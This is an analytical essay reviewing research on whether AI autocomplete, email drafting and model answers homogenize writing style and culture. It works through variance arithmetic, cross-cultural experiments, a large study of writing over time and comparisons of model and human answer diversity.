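| | Group means | Variance within | Variance between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 and 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
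| One group moves toward the other | 5 and 6 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Both groups move toward each other | 3.5 and 4.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Members of each group become alike | 2 and 6 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |

The total is 4.25 each time. If the group means converge, an outsider can hardly tell the groups apart, though people within each group differ from one another as much as before. The groups stay as distinct as they were if the members of each one start writing in nearly the same way. The total alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened or whose writing changed.

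For the same reason, the rise in similarity between Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54 doesn't by itself prove that the two countries' typical writing came closer together. The average squared difference between a person from one group and a person from the other is the sum of the two variances within the groups and the squared distance between the means. At the start, this is 4 + 4 + 16 = 24. It falls to 9 if one group's mean moves to 5, but it also falls to 16.5 if the means stay the same and the members of each group become more alike.

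A better test is to have a program guess which country a writer comes from. If each group in the example follows a bell curve, guessing the group with the nearer mean is right 84 percent of the time at the start. That falls to 60 percent if one group moves to 5, but rises to nearly 100 percent if the members within each group instead become alike. Agarwal and colleagues trained such a program. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 percent on texts written without autocomplete to 83.5 percent on texts written with it, so the two countries' averages moved closer together, relative to the spread within each country.

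For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 percent without autocomplete to 60 percent with it. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 55 percent of the time. The 60 percent is a rough figure because it is based on only 65 emails. But an email about leave doesn't mention foods such as biryani that could identify the writer's country, so the fall suggests that autocomplete changed more than the choice of subject.

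### Cowen's argument about trade

The economist Tyler Cowen (2002), in *Creative Destruction*, used the same distinction to defend globalization. When one society sells an artwork to another, diversity within the buying society rises because people there have more to choose from, but diversity across the two societies falls because they become more alike. Mexicans can drink frappuccinos, for example, and Americans can read Carlos Fuentes. Cowen thinks that critics who look for differences between societies count only the loss. He also distinguishes the variety that exists from the variety people can enjoy, and says that the world's great diversity in 1450 benefited hardly anyone.

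The scale can illustrate his case too. Suppose half of the group at 2 adopts the style of the group at 6, and the other half does not change. The first group's mean becomes 4, and the variance within it doubles to 8. The average variance within groups rises from 4 to 6, while the variance between groups falls from 4 to 1. Total variance falls only from 8 to 7, and people in the first group now have neighbours who write differently.

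In the autocomplete experiment, by contrast, writing became more alike within both countries as well as between them. A likely reason is that trade adds foreign goods to local ones and different people pick different things, whereas the autocomplete offered everyone much the same next words. Cowen could answer that he is counting the options people have, while the experiment measured what they wrote. An Indian who can ask a chatbot for an email in any tone probably has more options than before, but people in the experiment could only accept or ignore the suggestions they were shown.

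Cowen admits that exchange harms some small, isolated cultures that depend on having little internal variety, and he mentions the decline of bark-cloth making in Tahiti as one of many losses. But he argues that anyone who values diversity should also value change over time, and not want to freeze Bali as it was in 1968. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (Liu, 2026) reports a related point about AI from the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, who says that the number of languages is falling but new cultures keep appearing on a smaller scale.

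### Diversity as good in itself

One argument for minding a fall in either kind of diversity is that diversity is valuable in itself. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* that cultural diversity in communication "is itself a value". UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* (2001) seems to support this view, because it calls cultural diversity "as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature".

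The comparison with species makes the case attractive. Many people think the world is poorer when a beetle species dies out, even if nobody ever used it or saw it. Similarly, if in a hundred years every Indian family celebrated Diwali with gifts and a pleasant dinner, and nobody remembered the goddess or the lamps, many people would say something valuable had been lost. Pointing out that nobody was unhappy about it would not refute them.

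The declaration doesn't go that far. Its sentence about biodiversity calls cultural diversity "a source of exchange, innovation and creativity", and Article 3 adds that diversity widens everyone's options. Both are claims that diversity is useful, so a critic of autocomplete who relies on them has to show that people have lost options or ideas. Article 4 forbids anyone to invoke cultural diversity against human rights, and Article 5 gives people the right to take part in the cultural life of their choice. The biodiversity comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a custom, unlike a species, can disappear when the people who kept it come to prefer something else.

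Someone who values diversity for its own sake must also say which diversity. If only total diversity matters, the three outcomes in the table that end at 4.25 are equally bad, but few people would judge them so. The choice of groups matters too. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) examines whether language models flatten the oral storytelling traditions of India's different regions. When the description of Malabar biryani becomes merely "rich", part of the loss is a difference between Indian regions, which a comparison of India with the United States doesn't measure.

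### An unequal burden

A critic can object to the autocomplete without claiming that diversity is good. In the table, the means end up one point apart whether one group moves three points or each group moves one and a half. If only one group moves, its members can complain that they bear the whole burden of a similarity that others also caused or benefit from. That complaint doesn't apply if both groups move equally, even though the same amount of diversity is lost.

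The email experiment by Sakai and colleagues is some of the best evidence for this argument. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees write three emails to a boss, each in their own language: one alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic draft. The researchers then counted polite and indirect expressions per 100 words. The Japanese writers' score fell by 3.70 with the direct draft and hardly changed with the indirect one. The Americans' score rose by 4.90 with the indirect draft and hardly changed with the direct one. Writers kept either draft nearly whole, and on average at least 87 percent of the words in the final email came from it. People who keep that much of a draft end up close to its style, so those whose own style was furthest from it change the most.

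Adopting the other culture's style may also be riskier for one group than for the other. Sakai and colleagues suggest that a Japanese employee who apologises too little to a superior risks giving real offence, while an American who apologises too much risks very little.

Since Americans' writing also shifted when the draft was in a style foreign to them, the burden falls on anyone whose style is far from the tool's default. That default can change with the language of the request. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote more indirect drafts when asked in Japanese, so a Japanese employee would normally get a draft closer to their own style than the direct one in the experiment, for which the researchers deliberately chose the most contrasting pairs of drafts.

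The main problem with the argument is that the measured burden on Indian writers is small. They saved as much time as Americans. They edited at least one suggestion in 63.5 percent of tasks, against 59.4 percent for Americans, which Agarwal and colleagues present as extra effort. But each percentage has a margin of error of more than four points, so the gap could easily be noise. Their deeper worry is that people may come to see their own culture through someone else's phrases, and a single writing session can't test that. Even if the burden were proven, it might be better to share it than to avoid it. Someone who learns English for a job takes on a burden that a native speaker doesn't, and a fair employer pays for the lessons without wishing that the two had no common language.

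### Whose wish for variety counts

People inside a culture may have no duty to stay different for the pleasure of people outside it. Cowen writes that one could not hope for a world in which a people "were kept isolated and poor simply to enhance the diversity available to us". Tomlinson's tourist, who enjoys comparing cultures, is also an outsider in this sense. An Indian who earns two dollars for writing four short texts has no obligation to write about the goddess Laxmi, and expecting it may even be condescending. Cowen complains that people who demand cultural purity treat non-Western artists as tradition-bound craftworkers, and points out that the beads in South African Ndebele art first came from what is now the Czech Republic.

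This answers outsiders' complaints, but insiders also complain, in defence of culture they use themselves. Jill Walker Rettberg, who lives in Norway, discusses the Norwegian children's book *When the Robbers Came to Cardamom Town* in *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In the book, townspeople reform three thieves, who later save the town from a fire. Rettberg thinks the story supports Norway's preference for rehabilitation over punishment, and fears that American plots from chatbots will crowd it out.

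The argument also assumes that the insiders chose the change. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, repeated the autocomplete experiment with 149 Indians and Americans and showed some of them a chart of values attributed to the AI. People who saw the chart relied on the AI about 20 percent less. If one chart can reduce reliance that much, pressing the Tab key is weak evidence of a settled preference. The drop isn't evidence of the opposite preference either, because most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values on the chart, and the chart may just have made people warier of AI.

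Some insiders may be affected by choices they didn't make. If most people in an office send blunter emails, a colleague who still apologises at length may start to seem odd. Sakai and colleagues expect norms to drift in this way, but they did not test it. They also can't tell whether the writers in their study noticed that a draft clashed with their usual manner and accepted it anyway, or never noticed. If the writers noticed and didn't mind, outsiders have little ground to object. If they never noticed, some might object themselves once they saw their two emails side by side.

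## Writing style across 880,000 texts

The experiments described so far involved at most a few hundred writers at a time, paid to write short texts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) looked for convergence in more than 880,000 texts, most of which people had written for their own reasons. Three of the team also wrote the opinion paper that extended the case for variety from stories to thinking in general. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

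Nearly nine in ten of the 880,000 texts were used in an analysis of writing over time, which can show that writing changed after ChatGPT's release but not that ChatGPT caused the change. The evidence about cause comes from roughly 10,000 texts that language models rewrote for the study.

### Before and after ChatGPT's release

The analysis over time used 318,490 stories from a Reddit fiction forum, 379,583 local news articles from the American site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. The texts run from January 2018 to November 2024, except for the Patch articles, which end a year earlier. The researchers scored each text's complexity by averaging five measures. Four describe vocabulary, such as how many different words a text has for its length, and the fifth is the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of the scores in each month.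 If the variance falls, the texts are becoming more alike in complexity, whether they are simple or elaborate on average.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance declined in all three collections. The abstracts had already been growing more alike, and their variance began falling almost three times as fast. The Reddit stories had shown no clear trend before the release. Sourati and colleagues describe both a sharp drop at the release and a lasting decline, but only Patch shows the sharp drop. That drop is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, since many local reporters would have had to start using it within weeks.

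The researchers also ran a Granger test, which checks whether past AI use helps predict later variance beyond what the variance's own history predicts. They estimated AI use with a detector that flags unusually predictable text. AI use helped predict the variance for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but Patch, the collection with the clearest drop, showed no measurable link to AI. The Reddit result is fragile because the test looks back 20 months, which means fitting 41 numbers to about 62 months of data.

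Liu mentions a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles that found changes at a similar time. After ChatGPT's release, authors published more, and their articles became more alike in content and style. But timing has misled researchers before. In Liu and Shu's data, Reddit comments got shorter, which looked like convergence. Vocabulary measures depend on a text's length, and a change in who posts to a forum could also alter the variance.

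### What rewriting does

For the experiment, Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro either to rephrase each text or to correct its syntax and grammar. The original and edited versions of a text differ only in the model's edits, so this part of the study does show that the models caused the differences.

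Three models, two requests and two collections give twelve comparisons. The variance of complexity fell by more than chance would explain in ten of them. Sourati and colleagues report falls of 21 to 50 percent, though one of the ten was only 18 percent. The largest fall, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, came when Llama rephrased the stories. But the variance rose by 23 percent when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

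Other kinds of text gave mixed results. Speeches from the US Congress became much more alike when any of the three models rewrote them. Student essays varied as much after GPT-3.5 rephrased them as before, and Facebook posts became more varied when it put them into plain language. Sourati and colleagues call the effect "a systematic property of LLM rewriting", but their appendix supports only the weaker claim that rewriting usually narrows style.

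The rewrites mostly preserved the content. In 87 percent of cases, the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a similarity above 0.95. The scale of such scores depends on the embedding model, so a small human check is useful. Four of the researchers compared 20 pairs of stories and rated them 2.97 out of 3 for sameness of information. Burtch's finding about contest code looks similar, since the wording converged but the approaches apparently did not.

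The experiment shows the effect of giving AI a finished text and accepting every change it makes. A writer who accepts only a few suggestions will see their text change less. Full acceptance is plausible, though, since employees in the email experiment kept their AI drafts nearly whole.

### Guessing the author's traits

Writing style can reveal an author's traits. To see how much of this survives rewriting, Sourati and colleagues used texts by people whose traits they knew from records or questionnaires: speeches by 710 members of Congress, 2,348 stream-of-consciousness essays by psychology students, Facebook posts by people who had filled in a survey of moral values, and reactions to news stories by 57 online workers who had taken an empathy test. The researchers trained programs to guess the traits from the original texts, then ran the same programs on the rewrites.

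The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a program finds more of a group's members and mislabels fewer others as members. The last column shows how much of the program's advantage over random guessing disappeared.

| Trait | Random guessing | Original text | Rewritten text | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
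| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

Sourati and colleagues report an average loss of about six points, which is large because the programs were not very good to begin with. Rewriting removed between a third and a half of what they could detect about most traits, and nearly everything they could detect about age.

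After rewriting, the programs also more often misjudged authors as older, male, Democratic or less empathetic, and they classified many Republican speeches as Democratic. So the rewriting partly replaced a true signal with a false one. The researchers trained the programs only on unedited text, so the loss of accuracy shows that existing tools work less well on edited text. A program trained on edited text might detect other clues.

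The evidence about particular words also needs care. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the study, lists the link between extraversion and pronouns among those that rewriting weakened, but the correlation went from 0.064 to 0.055. It was tiny before and after, and it stopped counting as significant because it crossed a statistical threshold. Other changes were more substantial. Women in Congress used more negative-emotion words than men did, and rewriting shrank that difference from 0.25 of a standard deviation to 0.09.

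### How a shared assistant could narrow style

Sourati and colleagues attribute the narrowing to how developers train language models. The models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, which favours common patterns, and training on the preferences of a limited group of human raters narrows their output further. The researchers expect the trend to intensify as AI-influenced text enters the training data of later models.

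Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, put this kind of loop into a mathematical model. A writer's style is a list of proportions, for example how often they write "however" rather than "but". After each session with the assistant the style changes to

new style = (1 − α) × current style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style],

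where α is how quickly the writer adapts and λ is how much weight they give the assistant. After many rounds the writer settles at the mixture in the square brackets. The value of α affects only how long that takes.

Suppose Ann would naturally write "however" 80 percent of the time and Ben 20 percent, while the assistant starts out using it 90 percent of the time. Ann and Ben both give the assistant a weight of one half.

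| Assistant | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Shared, never updated | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| Shared, retrained on both writers' text | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Personal, retrained half on own text and half on everyone's | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Personal, retrained only on own text | 80% | 20% | 60 |

A shared assistant halves the gap between Ann and Ben to 30. Retraining it on what they write moves them both back toward their own average but does not change the gap, so the retraining loop that worries Sourati and colleagues does not narrow style any further here. This result depends on everyone giving the assistant the same weight. When Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 writers who gave it different weights, retraining the assistant left less variety than keeping it fixed.

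Personalization preserves differences to the extent that each person's assistant learns from that person's own text. In the simulations, switching from identical feedback for everyone to entirely individual feedback tripled the remaining diversity, from 0.057 to 0.171. The differences also depend on Ann and Ben each keeping a preferred style that never changes. If they gave the assistant a weight of 1, a shared assistant that never changed would make them write identically.

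The model also has a version in which writers choose their own λ. They gain b from sounding polished, lose c by departing from their own style, and gain θ from standing out from other writers. If all writers have the same values and their quirks are unrelated, each one chooses

λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c),

while the best choice for the group is the same formula with 2θ in place of θ, provided that b is larger than 2θ. The reason is that each writer's distinctiveness also makes everyone else stand out more, and no one takes that benefit into account. With b = 5, c = 2 and θ = 2, writers choose 0.6 when 0.33 would be best for them all. With θ = 0 they conform even more, at 0.71, and that is also the best choice for the group. So the case with more convergence is the harmless one. The model has the same structure as Doshi and Hauser's social dilemma, and it has the same gap in evidence, since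 nobody has measured θ. Thejaswi and colleagues tested the model only on simulated writers.

### Writers who moved away from AI style

*Writing in Symbiosis*, a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gave a different picture. Doshi and Li followed 2,100 people on the chat platform Discord who had written enough both before and after ChatGPT's release. (Vivan Doshi is not the Doshi of the story experiment.) They compared how easily each text could be predicted by two models, an older one that they had trained only on text from before 2022 and Llama 3, from 2024. A text counted as AI-like if it was easy for Llama 3 to predict and hard for the older model.

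Doshi and Li call 18 percent of the writers "adopters", whose writing became more AI-like, and 21 percent "resistors", whose writing became less so or kept its earlier complexity. Another 41 percent wrote more about AI but changed their style only moderately, and the remaining 20 percent fitted no group. The average AI-likeness of writing on Discord rose by 23 percent in early 2023 and later fell 18 percent from its peak, which would put it almost back where it started. In computer science papers, it similarly rose by 15 percent and then fell 12 percent.

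Doshi and Li also report that themes converged, but they mean that people used more words from a list of 47 AI-related terms. More people naturally talked about ChatGPT after it appeared, much as Liu and Shu's Reddit users converged for a few weeks on whatever was in the news. The increase is weak evidence that people's ideas became more alike.

The finding about style doesn't contradict the rewriting experiment. Software can push every text it edits toward the same style while some people edit with it less or deliberately write in another way. The finding also doesn't show that the population as a whole became more varied, because the groups describe the direction in which each person's style changed, not how much styles differ between people. The label "resistor" implies a motive, but Doshi and Li acknowledge that they did not check the groups against what writers themselves report. They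 also acknowledge that their study is observational.

The reversal fits an argument that Liu reports from a September 2026 feature in Nature, which is also the source of Acerbi's remark about new cultures. In Liu's account, culture doesn't become too uniform because people want to be distinctive, and they want this more when they fear that readers will mistake their words for a machine's. Many people now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

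This reaction probably works best on habits that people notice. A writer can easily drop a word that has become a joke, but few writers know how often they use pronouns. Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting sharply reduced pronoun use. Avoiding the same words also makes people's writing slightly more alike. Still, the argument is a good reason not to assume that the trend of 2023 and 2024 will continue, and the Reddit and abstract data end in November 2024.

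### Less personal signal as harm and as protection

Sourati and colleagues call the clues to a writer's traits "double-edged". Programs guess those traits less accurately after a text is rewritten, and this finding can support judging the change either good or bad.

The loss can be seen as harmful. A chatbot could remove early signs of Alzheimer's disease from people's writing, and perhaps signs of depression too, since Sourati and colleagues cite research linking depression to language. Their own evidence for such missed diagnoses is indirect, because the traits they tested were not illnesses. Some of the research they cite also used recorded speech, which a writing assistant doesn't change. The harm to social research is easier to show. A researcher who analysed the rewritten speeches would wrongly conclude that men and women in Congress hardly differ in their use of negative words, and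 would overestimate the number of Democrats.

The loss can also be seen as protective. Advertisers, hostile governments and prejudiced employers can all use a program that guesses a person's politics or age from an email. Sourati and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Valentin Hofmann and others, who found that language models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. Doshi and Li cite work by Weixin Liang and others showing that AI detectors are biased against non-native writers of English. A writer who can remove the traces of a dialect or a first language has some defence against such treatment. But the rewriting study didn't test whether a writer's first language could be guessed, so it doesn't show how well this defence works. The false signals weaken it further, since a reader who wrongly takes someone for an older Democrat may treat them just as unfairly.

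Protecting some writers can also disadvantage others. Sourati and colleagues warn that employers may favour applicants whose AI-assisted text sounds conventional over those whose own writing is distinctive but less polished. A second-language applicant who uses an AI assistant would then gain, while one who cannot afford it or prefers not to use it would fall further behind.

As with the Alzheimer's signs, both judgments are about the lost signal and would hold even if nobody else's writing had changed. An assistant that preserves the signal therefore removes both the harm and the protection. If everyone had the fully personal assistant from the last row of the table, Ann and Ben would write as differently as ever, and a doctor and a profiler could again infer things about them from their writing. Someone who wants to hide her background would be better off with the shared assistant.

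Choosing between these interpretations depends on who is reading the text, why, and whether the writer would agree to it. A patient who wants a diagnosis can write a page without the assistant, so the assistant does little to hinder diagnosis as long as her doctor knows to ask for one. A job applicant usually cannot ask an employer not to notice her dialect. If people should control what their writing reveals about them, these two cases favour keeping the assistant and telling doctors about it.

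The evaluator also needs to know how useful the signal was. An F1 score of 0.66, where guessing gets 0.51, is poor grounds for telling one person that she is ill, though it may be good enough for an advertiser sorting a million people. The effect on research that uses old archives is harder to judge, because nobody can ask the writers for unedited copies.

Consent does not settle every case either, because someone in the early stages of dementia, or someone thinking of suicide, may not know there is anything to look for or may not want anyone to look. A relative who noticed a change in their letters might save their life, but a company scanning the same letters would be intruding. An evaluator who measures only how much signal is lost would record the same number in both cases.

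## Many models answering the same question

If one assistant pulls everybody's writing toward its own style, people could recover some variety by using different assistants, but only if those assistants differ. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that assistants mostly give similar answers to open-ended questions, and named the pattern the "Artificial Hivemind". Researchers still disagree about how much of this pattern the study's measurements establish.

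### Rivers and weavers

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and gave each one to 25 models, 50 times per model. Their best-known example asks for a metaphor about time. They turned the 1,250 answers to it into embeddings and reduced these to a two-dimensional map. The Decoder's news report *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* repeated their description of the map as having only two dominant clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In the current version of the paper, they more cautiously describe two visually prominent regions.

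Across all 100 requests, one model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Some answers shared exact wording. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies on different continents, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

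About 15 percent of the requests in the larger collection asked for brainstorming or ideas. Jiang and colleagues feared that people who keep seeing uniform answers will come to think alike, which they called a long-term safety risk. They also worried that a common Western metaphor, such as time as a river, could crowd out other cultures' ways of describing time. All their requests were in English, so they could not check whether the models offer the river metaphor to people who would otherwise have used another image.

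### One dominant metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues, at Stanford, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 12 topics, and also re-examined 2,150 of the original answers about time, which came from 43 models. In the new data, flattening the embeddings to a two-dimensional map kept only 25 to 41 percent of the variation, and keeping 90 percent took between 60 and 110 dimensions. Even the flattened map for time showed about six groups. They also ran three kinds of clustering program on the full embeddings. None produced two groups for the new answers, and one produced between 22 and 41, depending on the topic.

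Clusters of embeddings are not the same as ideas, so a language model, Claude Fable 5, also read each answer and noted what the answer compared time to. "River" appeared in 604 of the 750 new answers, or 80.5 percent. A sculptor appeared in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. In the original answers, the river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent.

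The claim of two clusters was therefore wrong, but dropping it barely weakens the case that the models give similar answers. One dominant metaphor with some rare ones is, if anything, more uniform than two rival metaphors would be. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't dispute the concentration. Their better objection is that time was a favourable example, because individual models repeated themselves more on it than on any of the other eleven topics.

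### Two effective numbers

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers offered several metaphors. To summarise such a list in one figure, Schaeffer and colleagues used the effective number, which is the number of equally common metaphors that would be as varied as the actual mix. If p is each metaphor's share, it is

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p).

Two equally common metaphors give a value of 2, and three give 3. Three metaphors with shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent give only 1.89, because the two rare ones add little. A value near 2 can therefore come from two equally common metaphors or from one dominant metaphor and a few rare ones, and the shares are needed to tell which.

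For the new answers about time, the effective number of metaphors is 6.23 or 1.86, depending on whether one includes the 132 answers that offered the user several metaphors to choose from. Counting every mention in every answer gives 1,229 mentions, about half of them from those 132 answers. The river accounts for 49 percent of all mentions, and the effective number is 6.23. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, the river accounts for 85.1 percent, and the effective number is 1.86.

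The higher figure describes the ideas the models offer, and the lower one describes the answers they give when they give only one. A user who reads a whole menu of ideas gets real variety, but five of the 15 models wrote most of the menus, so many users would never see one. Both figures are correct, but the higher one supports calling the models varied and the lower one supports calling them uniform.

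### What a score of 0.8 means

The similarity scores had a weak baseline, because almost any two sensible answers to the same question are more alike than answers to unrelated questions. Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers to the same question that used different ideas, such as a river and a thief. To find these pairs, they grouped the original models' answers in two ways and compared only answers from different groups. A clustering program grouped the answers to 50 questions, and Claude Fable 5 grouped 100 answers to each of 15 questions by main idea.

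| Pairs of answers to the same question | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, sorted by Claude Fable 5 | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |

For the last row, Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to make answers more varied. With ordinary settings, the figures were at least as high.

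A score above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two answers share an idea, since a fifth to a third of pairs with different ideas also score that high. But pairs of the models' answers do so two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after the stricter comparison.

The stricter comparison leaves out every pair that shares an idea, so it can show what the scale means but not how often two people would have had the same idea. The river, for example, is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and Schaeffer and colleagues trace it to Heraclitus. If 80 percent of people would also choose it, the models are reproducing human choices accurately. The researchers ran a small pilot on three questions to find out, but discarded the results because they suspected that most of the paid participants had submitted text written by a language model.

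### Models compared with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did compare models with people, though on different tasks. They gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests, which ask for unusual uses for objects such as a fork, a chain of words in which each suggests the next, and ten words as unrelated as possible. Individually, the models were about as original as the people. To compare variety, they kept seven models, each from a different company, and measured the average distance between two respondents' answers, where 0 means identical.

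| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Phrasing explains part of the gap. Keeping only one-word answers to the first test halved the difference, with distances of 0.708 and 0.850. The researchers also worried that participants had secretly used chatbots, so they compared their human results with tests earlier researchers had run in person before chatbots were common, and found roughly the same variety.

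Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for single words. "Name a tree" produced "oak" 95 percent of the time. For 20 of the 96 categories, Parikh could compare the models with American undergraduates who had listed examples around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students' first answers. In the 14 categories with full human data, and with one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The comparison is loose because the students listed as many examples as they could while the models gave only one, but the gap is large.

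Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, argue that baselines from paid participants understate human variety, because people who follow the same instructions become more alike. They instead used people who had highlighted passages in 120 web documents for their own purposes, and asked 18 models to rank the sentences of the same documents by importance. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader's or model's selection was 14 sentences. Two readers shared 4.1 of them, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7.

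Much of that overlap comes from a sentence's position and length. After subtracting the overlap that position and length predict, the readers shared 0.6 sentences and the two models shared 2.8. Those two models agreed unusually closely. The median pair among the 18 had 2.3 times the readers' adjusted agreement, and the smallest models agreed with each other no more than readers did.

The missing instructions also make this comparison harder to interpret, because the models all had the same task, while one reader may have been collecting quotations and another looking for a recipe. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe changed the goal they gave a model, its agreement with its own earlier choices fell to 39 percent of the usual level. They also found that they had compared each model's top choices with a random selection of each reader's. Selecting the models' choices at random too halved the gap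 between the readers and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. In all three studies the models were more alike than the people, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which people were studied and what they were doing.

### Where the favourites come from

Companies first train a base model to continue ordinary text, then tune it on example requests and answers, and later on people's preferences between answers. Many researchers blame the tuning for the lack of variety. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that answers were already very similar after the first round of tuning, before any training on preferences. They also tested base models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B completed "time is" in many ways, from "a rubber band" to "a worm". When the preceding text began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might, the completion was "a river" 87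 percent of the time. Two other base models mostly produced "a thief".

Fortier and colleagues also tried to teach the model an odd metaphor, time as a sandwich, by adding one example to the tuning data. The model still favored the river metaphor, and it took five to seven copies of the example for it to learn the sandwich metaphor. They conclude that tuning brings out and strengthens preferences the model already has, though they tested only five topics and tuned one small model.

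Parikh found evidence for this and some against it. Given a short list of the most popular answers, the base versions of several open models ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. But when asked to pick any word, the 105 models most often chose "serendipity", while one base model asked 200 times never chose it in 199 usable answers. After the first round of tuning, 14 percent of that model's answers were "serendipity".

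Even if the favourites come from human text, the models exaggerate them. Parikh calculated that if the models picked answers in proportion to how often the words occur in ordinary text, their favourite would have an average share of 12 percent. Its actual share was 63 percent. Where the preferences come from matters mostly for how to fix them. If they form in the first stage of training, changing the later stages may not be enough.

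### From models' answers to users' work

None of these studies looked at what people made with the answers. Wenger and Kenett write that if all models respond alike, people who use them for creative work will converge. For that to happen, users must ask similar things and keep the answers they get. Jiang and colleagues found overlapping phrases in the answers even when the question was reworded. But most people have their own material to add, and in Jo and Raghavan's experiment, writers usually edited the model's drafts, which were very similar to each other.

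A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the models offer the river 80 percent of the time, people writing alone choose it with probability h, and a share a of writers keep the model's metaphor. Then the share of texts with a river in them is

0.8 × a + h × (1 − a).

If h is 0.3 and nobody uses a model, 30 percent of texts contain a river metaphor. The share rises to 40 percent if a fifth of writers keep the model's metaphor (a = 0.2), and to 80 percent if all of them do. If h is 0.8, the share stays at 80 percent however many people use the models. Nobody has reliable figures for h or a, so the 80.5 percent is weak evidence of what readers will find in print. Only studies of finished work, such as submitted code, can measure such shares directly.

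The model studies are more informative about whether users can avoid convergence by using different models. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, all the AI ideas came from GPT-4. Wenger and Kenett's results suggest that giving each AI-assisted writer a different company's model would have restored less of the lost variety than one might hope.

Asking for originality helps somewhat. In Wenger and Kenett's test of unusual uses, telling models to be as bold and novel as possible raised their average distance from 0.459 to 0.576, still short of the human 0.738. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their metaphor requests, for example by telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify, but the effective number of ideas did not rise reliably.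 Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit and got durian 44 percent of the time and rambutan 34 percent. Raising the models' randomness is not an easy fix either, because it soon produced nonsense in Wenger and Kenett's tests, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*.

Similar answers can also mislead people who don't copy them. Parikh compares consulting three assistants to drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. Someone who asks three chatbots which points in a long report matter most, and gets the same list each time, may mistake this for three independent opinions and give the agreement too much weight. This is a reason to care about the similarity even if one doesn't value variety for its own sake. Telling users that the models tend to agree would remove much of this harm without changing the models.

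### Which spread would be right?

A human baseline shows how varied the answers would be if people gave them. It is tempting to treat that as how varied they ought to be, but this is a further step, and it needs a reason. Parikh's effective number of 2.2 gets a different verdict from each of three possible targets:

| Target | Effective number wanted | Verdict on 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the best answer | 1 | Too varied |
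| Answers vary as people's do | 8.9 | Too uniform |
| Fifty acceptable answers, all equally likely | 50 | Far too uniform |

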